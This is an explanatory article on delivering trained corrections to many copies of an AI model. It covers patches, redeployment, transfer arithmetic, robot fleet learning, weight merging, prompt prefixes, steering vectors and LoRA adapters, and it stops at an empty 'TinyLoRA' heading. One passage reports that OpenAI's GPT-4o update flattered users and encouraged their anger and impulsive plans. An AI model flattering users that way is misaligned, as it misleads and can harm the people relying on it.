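# Updating many copies of an AI model: small patches compared with full redeployment

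## The problem: one trained change and many copies

An AI model that many people use usually runs as independent copies on many machines. If its developer later trains the model to behave better, the improvement exists at first only on the machines where that training happened. The other copies keep the old behaviour until the developer updates them, either by replacing the whole model everywhere or by sending a much smaller file that contains only the difference.

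Suppose a developer's model has 7 billion weights and runs on 10,000 machines. Weights are the numbers by which a neural network multiplies the signals that pass through it. Training adjusts them, and a finished model is for practical purposes a large file of weights. For a model this size, the file takes up 14 GB, according to *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026), an engineering account from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and tools for AI developers. Users find that the model keeps giving an outdated instruction for a piece of equipment. The developer trains a correction on a few machines and it works there, but thousands of others still give the old instruction.

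A *copy* is one running instance of the model, and the *fleet* is the 10,000 copies that should all run the same model. During training the developer periodically saves the weights, and each saved state is a *checkpoint*. A *template* is a complete stored model from which the developer can create any copy from scratch. *Full redeployment* means loading a new template onto a copy, replacing everything it ran before. A *patch* is a file that turns one stated version of the model, its *base version*, into another, so the developer doesn't have to resend the whole model.

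The base version matters because many patches list positions in the model file and the new values to put there. Such a patch produces exactly the new model when applied to the right base version. If it is applied to any other version, the result is a mixture of two models, and nobody has trained or tested that mixture.

### What the weights look like in storage

The space needed for 7 billion weights depends on the format used to store each one. The usual formats divide a number's bits into a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent bits set the range, or how large or small a number can be, and the mantissa bits set the precision, or how finely the format can distinguish neighbouring numbers (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*). In the 16-bit format BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 also has 16 bits but gives three more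 of them to the mantissa, so its next number after 1 is about 1.00098. This leaves FP16 with a smaller range. Its largest number is about 65,500, whereas BF16 has about the same range as the 32-bit format FP32.

| Format | Bits per weight | Exponent and mantissa bits | Size of a model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 and 23 | 28 GB |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 and 7 | 14 GB |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 and 10 | 14 GB |
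| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 8 | 4 and 3 | 7 GB |
| MXFP4 | 4, plus a scale for each block of 32 weights | 2 and 1 | about 3.7 GB |

Developers commonly keep the master weights in FP32 during training, because rounding errors would otherwise build up over thousands of small steps (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). They run the model in BF16, so the copies receive only the rounded values. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that in its reinforcement-learning runs, about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same from one training step to the next. Patches for a 7-billion-weight model averaged 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the template. However, each patch covered only about six minutes of training, and a correction that takes longer to learn will usually change more weights.

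Two copies are exactly the same version only if they also use the same number format. A patch of BF16 values does not fit a copy whose owner has compressed the weights to 8 bits, even if both started from the same checkpoint.

### How a correction gets into the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using both for ChatGPT, with supervised fine-tuning first.

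A developer can sometimes leave the weights alone and change the instructions sent to the model with every request. *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code* (Yang and Lo, 2024) compared this with training. In ordinary software, a hotfix is a quick, temporary repair of one urgent fault. Here the fault was that code-writing models reproduced bugs that programmers had long since corrected. Adding a comment that described the correct code had earlier raised the output of corrected code by about 13% in a model with 350 million weights. Training raised it by up to 108% across the settings Yang and Lo tried. For a model with 2 billion weights, the trained fix was an adapter (a small set of added weights) that took up 13.9 MB. However, a change of instructions takes effect without a restart, while the trained fixes required reloading the model. The models were small even for 2024, so the percentages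 may not carry over to current ones.

### How long a transfer takes

For a file as large as a model, the time on the network depends almost entirely on two quantities:

transfer time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ link speed in bits per second

File sizes are usually in bytes and link speeds in bits per second. A byte has 8 bits, so the transfer time is the file size in bytes times 8, divided by the link speed. O'Reilly's *Primer on Latency and Bandwidth*, a chapter of a networking textbook, calls the difference in units a common source of confusion and gives the example of a 10 MB file, which takes 80 seconds on a 1 Mbit/s link. The 14 GB template is 112 billion bits, so on a 20 Mbit/s mobile link it takes 112,000,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 5,600 seconds, or about 93 minutes.

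This is a minimum for one copy, because the slowest link between sender and receiver limits the speed, and signals also take time to cover the distance and pass through routers. The travel and routing delays are small here, since O'Reilly puts a real round trip between New York and Sydney at 200 to 300 milliseconds. The load on the developer is a bigger concern. If all 10,000 copies download the template at once at 20 Mbit/s, the developer has to supply 200 Gbit/s for an hour and a half, or 140 TB in all.

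A download speed of 20 Mbit/s is slow but not unusual. The worldwide average for mobile networks was 105.70 Mbit/s in December 2025, according to Speedtest figures in TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026), but an average doesn't show how common slow connections are. *Third-Party Assessment of Mobile Performance in the 5G Era* (Rizvi, Heidemann and Plonka, 2025) found much lower speeds in the logs of a worldwide network of web servers. Among customers of five mobile carriers in four countries, the median user got 40 Mbit/s or less. At the Indian carrier, only a quarter got more than 25 Mbit/s. The connections may be capable of higher speeds than these, since a phone that requests little data doesn't use its connection's full capacity. Rizvi and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only connections that moved more than 1 MB and taking the best speed for each device.

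### Four settings

The running example does not specify where the 10,000 copies are. Developers face the same problem in at least four settings, and updates are difficult for a different reason in each.

**Servers that generate data for reinforcement learning.** Large training runs usually split the work between a trainer, the group of machines that adjusts the weights, and a fleet of servers that runs the model and produces the answers from which the trainer learns. The servers need fresh weights after every step or every few steps, so the developer may update them hundreds of times in a single run. Links inside one data centre are extremely fast. *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), by LMSYS, a group that works on software for running models, deals with a model of about 1 TB. For links between data centres, *Delta Weight Sync*, part of the documentation for the training framework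 slime, assumes hundreds of megabytes per second and treats sending the full model at every step as infeasible. The servers in Miahi and Belilovsky's run had about 400 Mbit/s over the public internet.

The developer normally controls all these machines, even when they are far apart. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a vendor's account of its own system, describes a run for the coding-tool company Cursor that used three and sometimes four clusters around the world. A server with the wrong weights produces misleading training data, which wastes computing time and may harm the next version of the model, but no customer uses the faulty copy.

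**A hosted product.** Here the copies also run in data centres under the developer's control. Customers use them over the internet and download nothing, so their connection speeds do not affect the update. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor ships a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Those five hours include collecting user reactions, training on them and testing the result, so copying files can take up only part of the cycle.

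A fault in a hosted product reaches many people quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model over two days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI then returned the copies to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. Although OpenAI had fast links to the copies and full control over them, the rollback took about 24 hours. The company said it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

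**Copies on customers' own machines.** A developer loses much of that control when customers run the model on their own machines. A customer may switch the machine off for a month, refuse the update or alter the weights, and the developer may not know which base version the machine has. Link speeds also vary widely. In the Speedtest figures, the worldwide average download speed for fixed broadband was 118.59 Mbit/s, well below the speeds assumed in the data-centre examples. Any fault in the model remains on each customer's machine until that machine installs the correction.

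The run that Miahi and Belilovsky describe resembles this setting in one respect. Anonymous volunteers operated the servers without disclosing their hardware, so separate machines checked whether each answer came from the right checkpoint. But volunteers who join a training run have a reason to stay up to date, while someone who installed a model last year and is happy with it has much less reason to update.

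**Robots and vehicles.** A robot that has to keep working without a connection needs its own copy of the model on board. *Helix*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a model that runs entirely on low-power processors in the robot. *Introducing Helix 02* describes its successor, which controls the whole body, including walking and balance. The developer may own such machines or keep strong rights over them, but they move around, lose their connection and cannot safely change models in the middle of a task. A fault can injure someone or break something, so a hurried update is harder to justify than it would be for a chatbot.

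Machines of this kind upload much more slowly than they download over mobile networks. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) looked for the best speeds available from three operators in Minneapolis and measured averages of 263 to 570 Mbit/s for downloads, but only 47 to 78 Mbit/s for uploads. *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (2026) found slower uploads under ordinary conditions, with speeds under 20 Mbit/s in 80% of its measurements. Upload speed matters if the few units that learned the correction are themselves robots, because they have to send what they learned to the developer before the rest of the fleet can receive it. At speeds below 20 Mbit/s, a robot would need more than the 93 minutes calculated above to send back its whole 14 GB model.

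### Speed, correct arrival and good behaviour

Evaluating an update means checking how fast the patch reaches the copies, whether it arrives correctly, and whether the changed behaviour is good. A favourable result on one of these is no evidence about the others.

A patch can be small and quick to send but still wrong. Engineers at Hugging Face tried to use the training algorithm's internal statistics to predict which weights would change, instead of comparing the old and new values. The prediction caught only about 30% of the changes, so a patch built from it would have left the copies without most of what the model had learned. The engineers went back to comparing the values directly.

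Developers can catch such errors with a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents. Almost any change to the file changes the number. In Miahi and Belilovsky's system, each patch carries a checksum of the weights that a copy should have after applying it. The copy computes a checksum of its rebuilt weights and rejects the patch if the two differ. All transfers in their runs passed this check. In the training framework described in verl's *Delta Weight Sync*, the receiver also verifies a checksum.

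A matching checksum shows that a copy has the same weights as the trainer's version, but not that this version behaves well. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update points to a damaged file or a failed transfer. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, and the resulting model did well in most tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The fault came from the training, so users would have received the same fault whether OpenAI had sent a patch or a complete template.

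## Learning the change on a few units and combining what they learned

A patch carries one set of changes, but the experience behind it usually comes from several units, meaning the robots or machines that learn before the rest of the fleet. These units can upload their experience to a central trainer, train separately and send back their changed weights, or supply examples for another model to imitate. The choice affects how much they have to upload and what happens to a skill that only one of them learned.

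### Pooling the experience

When units pool their experience, each one records what it sees and does. A central computer does all the training, using the combined recordings to train one model that it sends back to the units. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SOP* with ten two-armed robots from the manufacturer AgiBot. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. All ten ran the same vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. A person took over whenever a robot was about to fail, so the recordings showed how to recover from the model's own mistakes.

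After three hours of this training, the success rates on the three groups of tasks were 94%, 96% and 98%. The gain is clearer in a separate comparison, where a model that had started with only half of the usual human demonstrations improved from 57% to 80% in three hours. Adding 80 hours of new demonstrations, recorded without running the model, raised success only from 58% to 61%.

The central computer published a new version every 25 training steps, and the robots loaded it between attempts so that the model never changed in the middle of a task. Pan and colleagues put the delay at seconds to tens of seconds, while AGIBOT's own summary, *SOP* (2026), says "within minutes". Training adjusted only the parts of the model that handle vision and movement, so the robots received a file of about 780 MB containing just the updated weights. The unchanged language part has about 2 billion weights,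 and a complete copy of the model in BF16 would take up at least 4.6 GB. On the 20 Mbit/s link from the running example, the smaller file takes about 5 minutes to send and the complete model about 31.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to sixteen AgiBot robots and eight tasks. Four were grocery tasks. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, and each takes three to five minutes. The model also learned from failed attempts. A second network estimated how likely each action was to lead to success, and training moved the robot's model towards actions with higher estimates. The company's summary, AGIBOT Finch's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), presents learning from failures as the main difference from systems that keep only good examples. The training data combined human takeovers with the robots' own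 attempts.

A new version went out to the robots every 50 training steps. The median delivery took 38 seconds, and 99% took no more than 55. While the robots were working, training changed only the part of the model that produces movements. Wang and colleagues call the file they sent a policy checkpoint, but they don't give its size or say whether it left out the unchanged parts.

The average score rose from 0.76 to 0.95. Training on 652 hours of stored recordings had already brought it to 0.88 before the sixteen robots started, so their new experience accounts for less than half of the gain. On the four long tasks, evaluators scored each step and gave half credit for a step that needed a second try, so the 0.95 is not quite a success rate.

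The two experiments differ on the value of human corrections. Pan and colleagues got their best results by imitating corrections, but in Wang and colleagues' comparison, the same method reached only 0.73 on the long tasks, while learning from all outcomes reached 0.91. The quality of corrections also depends on who makes them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026), six people tried to pack a phone into its box by remote control, with success rates from 25% to 95%.

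Yu and colleagues also tested how often robots should receive a new version. With 16 robots packing phones, updating every 500 training steps led to 87% success, compared with 75% when updating every 100 steps and 80% when updating every 1,500. They suggest that very frequent updates leave the robots too little time to gather experience with each version. If so, it would not be worth sending a patch every few seconds, even if it were small enough to arrive that often.

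Pooling recordings from many robots requires a fast upload link. One recorded attempt at packing a phone took up 1.58 GB, and each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes, which amounts to a continuous upload of about 53 Mbit/s per robot. Yu and colleagues had a dedicated 30 Gbit/s link for their 96 robots. A robot with a 20 Mbit/s upload link would need more than ten minutes to send each recording, so it would fall behind. Text conversations are much smaller than the model, at a few kilobytes each compared with many gigabytes.

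### Averaging separately trained weights

If the recordings are too large or too private to upload, each unit can train its own copy and send only the result. The change that a unit has learned is

change = trained weights − starting weights

and the simplest way to combine several units is to average their changes and add the average to the starting weights.

Averaging weakens anything that only one unit learned. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and learning to open a new kind of door handle raises it to 0.58 in robot A. Robot B never encounters the handle, so its weight stays at 0.50. The average change is 0.04, so the combined weight is 0.54. If only one of a hundred robots encounters the handle, the average change is 0.0008. The next BF16 number after 0.50 is about 0.5039, so 0.5008 rounds back to 0.50 and the copies receive no change in that weight.

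Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so half the change may produce the whole skill or none of it. Repeating the training and averaging can help. If robot A starts again from 0.54, meets the handle again and returns to 0.58, the next average is 0.56, and the one after that is 0.57. This works only if A keeps meeting the handle and B's training doesn't push the weight back.

The developer can also add the changes instead of averaging them. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) popularised this method and called each change a task vector. The paper found that adding the vectors of several tasks, usually after scaling them down, could give one model several skills, and that subtracting a vector could weaken a behaviour. In the example, addition keeps robot A's full 0.08. But if both robots learn to open the handle, the sum is 0.16, twice what either needed,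 so the developer still has to choose a scale and test the result.

Both methods need a shared starting point, because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary. For example, a tiny network might have two neurons, one with an incoming weight of 1 that responds to positive inputs and one with an incoming weight of −1 that responds to negative inputs. A second network, trained from a different random start, may do the same job with the neurons in the opposite order, so its weights are −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks position by position gives weights of 0 and 0, and the resulting network doesn't respond to any input. Copies trained from the same checkpoint start with their neurons in the same order, so averaging them is reasonable as long as training hasn't moved them too far apart.

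*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies how to combine models trained by robots in fleets that gather more data than they can store or transmit. Its method, FLEET-MERGE, accounts for differences in neuron order when combining models. A model merged from ones trained on 50 tasks in Meta-World, a simulated environment for robot arms, did well on nearly all of the tasks.

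### Fewer and smaller exchanges between trainers

Averaging can also happen many times during training. In the most common arrangement, several machines work on different examples and average their results after every step, which requires very fast links. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each machine take a number of steps alone before they average. Miahi and Belilovsky applied it to reinforcement learning with four machines, which they call workers. A round goes as follows:

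1. All four workers copy the same weights.
2. Each takes eight training steps on its own (four steps for one of the models tested).
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the shared starting weights. This is the change defined above with the sign reversed.
4. The workers average these differences, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared weights. It also carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds, which smooths out differences between them.

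The differences are in FP32, so for a model with about 7 billion weights, each worker must send 30.5 GB per round. Miahi and Belilovsky's version, PULSELoCo, sends much less. A worker checks whether each weight's change would alter the BF16 value the model computes with. If so, it sends the change in full precision. Otherwise it keeps the change and adds it to the next round's change, a technique known as error feedback.

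For the weight of 0.50, a change has to exceed about 0.002 to alter the BF16 value. A worker that learns a change of 0.0008 per round sends nothing in the first two rounds. In the third, its total reaches 0.0024 and it sends the full amount. If the other workers send nothing for that weight, PULSELoCo counts them as zero, so the average across the four workers is only 0.0006. The shared weights are in FP32, so they keep this small step, and later steps can add to it. Error feedback therefore saves small changes until they are large enough to send, but averaging can still shrink them.

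In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, workers sent between 3.6% and 5.2% of the values in each round. For the largest model, this reduced the data sent from DiLoCo's 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB, a factor of more than 17. Exchanging full results after each of the eight steps would have taken about 138 times as much data as PULSELoCo. PULSELoCo sometimes learned more slowly at first, but its final accuracy on mathematics problems differed from DiLoCo's by no more than the variation between repeated runs of the same method.

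These results are weak evidence about sharing a skill that only one unit has learned, because all four workers trained on the same collection of mathematics problems. The method also needs faster connections than most robots have. With 50 seconds of computing between exchanges, Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that PULSELoCo needs about 2.6 Gbit/s to keep the processors busy 90% of the time, compared with 44 Gbit/s for DiLoCo. Each unit must be able to train the model, which takes several times as much memory as running it. For now, the method can connect a few well-equipped training sites, but the fleet still needs a patch or a template made from the result.

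### Learning by imitation

A developer can also use a trained unit's outputs to teach its new skill to another model. The developer runs the trained unit on many prompts or tasks, keeps the good results and trains the other model on them. The two models don't need the same starting point, number format or even architecture, so this method is useful when the fleet contains several kinds of model. But each kind needs its own training run and its own patch. Training on the outputs may also give the other model traits that the developer didn't intend to teach.

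An earlier robot method called RLDG worked this way, according to Pan and colleagues. It trained a separate specialist model for each task by reinforcement learning, recorded the specialists doing their tasks, and trained one general model to imitate the recordings. Pan and colleagues object that this takes a separate training run for every task and that each specialist learned on a single robot.

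Yu and colleagues trained a shared model to imitate successful attempts pooled from across the fleet. People reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure, but didn't demonstrate or correct anything at this stage. When an attempt failed, the system took about three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searched successful attempts, including those of other robots, for similar moments. It then used these moments more often in training. Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 81% to 97% on two robots that had supplied none of the training data.

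In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the model's success rate rose from 79% to 87% with the search. When Yu and colleagues switched off the search and let the model imitate all successful attempts equally, the rate fell to 64%. Most successful recordings presumably show the model doing what it can already do, so adding more of them doesn't necessarily teach it to handle the difficult moments.

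### Whether a few units represent the fleet

All of these methods assume that what a few units learn will suit the rest. Yu and colleagues' data allow an unusually direct test of this assumption, because the team varied the number of training robots and always tested the result on the same two robots outside that group. Each figure below is a success rate over 120 attempts from the first stage of their experiment, in which people corrected the robots.

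| Task | Before corrections | Trained on 1 robot | Trained on 4 robots | Trained on 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 36% | 86% | 91% | 98% |
| Folding clothes | 65% | 77% | 81% | 86% |
| Charging a phone | 16% | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Assembling a stool | 63% | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| Packing a phone | 2% | 2% | 33% | 65% |

Training on one robot was enough to improve flower arranging and folding, but it almost destroyed the model's existing ability to assemble stools, which fell from 63% to 2%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger groups also had more data, and the table can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety. But a shortage of data alone would hardly explain such a large fall.

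Pan and colleagues saw a milder effect in grocery restocking, where three hours of training gave 80.5% success with one robot and 92.5% with four. The effect may have been milder because they kept mixing older demonstrations into the training data, while Yu and colleagues trained only on the new corrections at this stage. Mixing in old data is an easy precaution for a developer who has only a few units to learn from.

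The later imitation stage also needed a fairly large group of robots. The success rate for phone packing started at 79%. After training on four robots it was 51%, with eight it was 71%, with 16 it was 87%, and with 96 it was 98%. An update trained on only four or eight robots would therefore have made the fleet worse at this task, however small the patch.

These were all robots of the same model at a single site. Even so, in the 96-robot run some robots succeeded in most of their attempts and others failed in most of theirs, so the choice of units matters as well as their number. Sharing a skill between robots with different bodies is harder, because different joints and movement limits often prevent a task programmed for one robot from running on another. *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (Luterbacher, 2026) describes a method from the Swiss university EPFL that turns a human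 demonstration into a general description of the movement and then fits it to each robot's limits. Three different commercial robots used it to push, place and throw a wooden block. The robots shared the description of the task, which a patch to one robot's weights could not have replaced.

There is less evidence about new sites and users. In Pan and colleagues' grocery test, typically about 70% of the test objects had also appeared during training. AGIBOT reports large improvements in places its model had never seen, but only after the robots had trained there for a few hours, so the result doesn't show that learning at one site helps at another. Developers of hosted products can learn from more people. Cursor, for example, trains on live user reactions, though its users are mostly programmers.

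A small group of robots may never meet a rare failure that a large fleet would meet often. Suppose a failure happens on average once in 1,000 hours of operation. Wang and colleagues' sixteen robots collected about 60 hours of experience between them, which gives a 6% chance of meeting the failure at least once. The 96 robots ran for about 660 hours, which gives a 48% chance. A fleet of 10,000 robots would meet it about ten times an hour. A small trial without a particular failure is also weak evidence that the failure is rare. After 60 hours without one, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a rate of one in 20 hours, or 500 failures an hour across the fleet.

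Training on more units reduces this problem only slowly. A more practical approach may be for the whole fleet to report its failures and a few units to practise those situations. The reports can be short, since Yu and colleagues' search needed only about three seconds of each failed attempt, which even a robot with a slow upload link could send.

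## What a patch can consist of, and how small it can be

The size of a patch depends largely on where in the model it acts. A developer can add to the model's input, add numbers partway through its computation, or change its weights.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and which has about 7 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer multiplies them by several large matrices of weights and adds the results to them. After the last layer, the model uses the vectors to predict the next token. The sizes below are for a model with these dimensions and 16 bits per number.

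| Form of patch | What the developer sends | Typical size | Running cost | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited instruction | Text | Under 1 KB | Longer input for every request | Delete the text |
| Learned prefix | 50 vectors | 0.4 MB | Longer input for every request | Stop adding the vectors |
| Steering vectors | One vector per layer | 0.26 MB | One addition per layer | Stop adding the vectors |
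| LoRA adapter | Two narrow matrices for each matrix it changes | 5 to 80 MB | Extra multiplications, or none after merging | Unload it, or restore the old weights |
| Changed weights | New values and their positions | From about 100 MB up to the whole 14 GB | None | Restore the old values |

### Edited instructions

In the running example, the developer could add the new equipment instruction to the text that the surrounding software sends to the model with every request. The developer could also change that software, for example to block any answer containing the old instruction. Either change is easy to reverse. However, the model has to process the added text each time, even when the user asks about something else, so hundreds of corrections would require a lot of extra computation.

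The effect can also be weak. In the larger of the two code-writing models that Yang and Lo tested, adding a comment reduced known bugs by 11% and increased corrected code by 6%, much less than training did. The effect was this small even though another program had written the comments from the corrected code, which a developer would rarely have.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested a plain safety instruction on three models with at most 9 billion weights each. The instruction reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 68% to 70% down to 28% to 57%. Stronger models may follow instructions more reliably.

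### A learned prefix

A written instruction can only use the vectors that belong to existing tokens. Prompt tuning instead trains a set of vectors, which need not correspond to any words, and places them before the user's input. The model's weights stay fixed, but the software that runs the model must accept vectors as well as text.

Arif and colleagues used this method for safety patches of 50 vectors. For Llama-2-7B, such a patch has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's weight count. They report a file size of 4.71 MB, but these numbers would need only 0.8 MB even at 32 bits each, so the file may contain something else. Either size would take less than two seconds to send over a 20 Mbit/s link.

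As in other learning by imitation, the method needs only the answers of a safer reference model, so the developer doesn't need that model's weights. Training starts from the vectors of a written safety instruction and has two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the prefix learns to make the old model reproduce the reference model's answers.
2. In direct preference optimisation, each example pairs a safe answer from the reference model with an unsafe one from the old model. Training makes the safe answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely, compared with the model without the prefix.

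The first stage alone left the model almost as toxic as before. The second stage alone reduced toxicity but damaged the quality of the text. Arif and colleagues discarded pairs in which the two answers were about equally safe or the preferred answer was itself unsafe. The toxicity patch needed 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of processor time.

They tested patches for three risks. The table shows seven of the nine combinations of risk and model, and lower figures are better.

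| What the test counted | Model | No patch | Written instruction | Prefix patch | Safer reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic answer in 25 attempts | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| | Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Sentences with gendered words | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
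| Harmful requests that succeeded | Mistral-7B | 70% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 68% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The patches clearly did more than the written instructions, but some of these figures need caution. In other tests in the same paper, Llama-2-7B with a toxicity patch gave toxic answers to 18% and 43% of prompts, so the 12.5% is not very stable. Vicuna-13B stopped writing gendered words, but its underlying preference for one gender's pronouns barely moved, from 0.45 to 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no preference. The reference model scored 0.14. In the test of harmful requests, the patched and reference models have identical text quality scores, to four decimal places, for all three models. This would be a strange coincidence unless each pair gave practically the same refusals.

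Arif and colleagues used MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to measure how much the toxicity patches weakened the models' other abilities. Llama-2-7B's score fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 66.0% to 65.9%. Aya-23's fell much more, from 49.4% to 44.0%. They ran this test only for the toxicity patches, so the results don't show whether the patches against harmful requests also made the models refuse harmless ones.

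Prefix patches are easy to attach and detach, but they don't combine well. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity prefix and a gender-bias prefix for Llama-2-7B, the model again gave toxic answers to 100% of the prompts. When they trained a second prefix on top of the first, it gave toxic answers to 83%. The best method was to continue training a single prefix on the second problem while mixing in examples of the first, but even this raised the share of toxic answers from 43% to 58%. A developer who has already sent one prefix should therefore probably train and test a joint replacement instead of sending another.

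A prefix may also be a poor way to teach new material. Yang and Lo tried one with 20 vectors, and it raised corrected code by only 5% in their larger model and lowered it by 19% in the smaller one. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much information different patches can hold by training them on random token sequences, which a model can predict only by memorising them. A prefix stored 0.19 bits per trained number, about a sixteenth of what a LoRA adapter of the same size stored. At that rate, a 50-vector prefix for Llama-2-7B would hold about 5 KB, enough for a revised instruction but not for a manual. This estimate is rough because the measurement comes from a single run on a model with only 2.2 million weights.

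### Steering vectors

A patch can consist of steering vectors, which act inside the model. The developer trains one vector for each layer, and each copy of the model adds it to that layer's output vectors. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, the patch has 131,072 numbers. Adding the vectors takes very little computation and doesn't lengthen the input, but the software running the model must be able to modify the output of every layer.

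In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained such steering vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, improved from 66.0% to 87.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, which matched the score from training all its weights. The version without instruction training improved from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% when all weights were trained. In most cases where steering fell short of full training, a small LoRA adapter closed much of the gap.

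The score of 1.1% on school problems probably understates the model's arithmetic ability, because the test counted an answer only if the model wrote it in a particular notation. Part of the gain may have come from learning that notation. This fits the common view, which *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes, that steering vectors strengthen computations a model already performs and don't add new ones. If that view is right, steering vectors are better suited to correcting habits than facts.

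The method also works on image generators. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors in the image model SD3.5-M. The resulting model did better than versions that others had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, both at writing legible text in images and on an automatic score of image quality. A separate test compared how well steering vectors and a LoRA adapter of the same size could reproduce earlier fine-tuning. The adapter was detectably better at reproducing supervised fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning.

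### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves such a matrix W unchanged and trains two much narrower matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The developer chooses r, which is called the rank. If r = 1, B might be the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, 4). Their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), and the second row is twice the first. A rank-1 update can change every weight, but all its rows must be multiples of the same row.

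The adapter needs r × (m + n) numbers. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 numbers at rank 1 and 131,072 at rank 16, or 0.8% as many as in the matrix itself. Across all the matrices that Arif and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B, the adapters contain 2.5 million numbers (5 MB) at rank 1 and 40 million (80 MB) at rank 16. Adapters don't have to grow in proportion to the model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites an adapter with 37.7 million numbers for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

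A copy can keep an adapter's matrices B and A separate and do the extra multiplications for every token, which makes it easy to switch between adapters or unload one. Or it can compute BA once and add it to W. As Li and colleagues point out, the merged adapter then adds no computation when the model runs. To undo the merge, the copy needs to keep the original weights or fetch them again, because rounding means that subtracting BA from 16-bit weights may not restore the old values exactly.

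Arif and colleagues' comparison of adapters with their safety prefix depends on whether the adapters are merged into the model's weights. On Llama-2-7B, a rank-16 adapter reduced toxicity by 73%, while a rank-1 adapter and the prefix each reduced it by 69%. The adapters made the model 22.5% to 24% slower, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. This slowdown suggests that the adapters had not been merged. If so, merging them would have made them faster than the prefix while reducing toxicity at least as much.

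Yang and Lo's 2024 hotfixes are an early example of using LoRA adapters as patches. They trained the adapters on one-line bug fixes from public code to make the corrected line more likely and the buggy line less likely. Training only against the buggy lines did not work, because the model then produced neither the bugs nor the corrections. In about 16,900 test completions by the model with 2 billion weights, exact copies of known bugs fell from 3,393 to 1,753, and exact copies of the corrections rose from 2,555 to 5,196. More than two thirds of the patched model's completions still did not contain an exact copy of the correction.

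Over a 20 Mbit/s link, the 13.9 MB adapter would take about 6 seconds to send and the 5.69 GB model 38 minutes. A second hotfix, meant to stop the models from revealing email addresses, needed 640 examples and, for the smaller model, five minutes of training. It reduced that model's leaked addresses from 859 to 6 per 10,000 outputs.

After the bug hotfix, the larger model could solve 30.4% of a set of 164 programming problems at least once in 100 attempts, down from 32.9%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model on unchanged code raised this to 31.1%.

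### TinyLoRA: an adapter with 13 numbers

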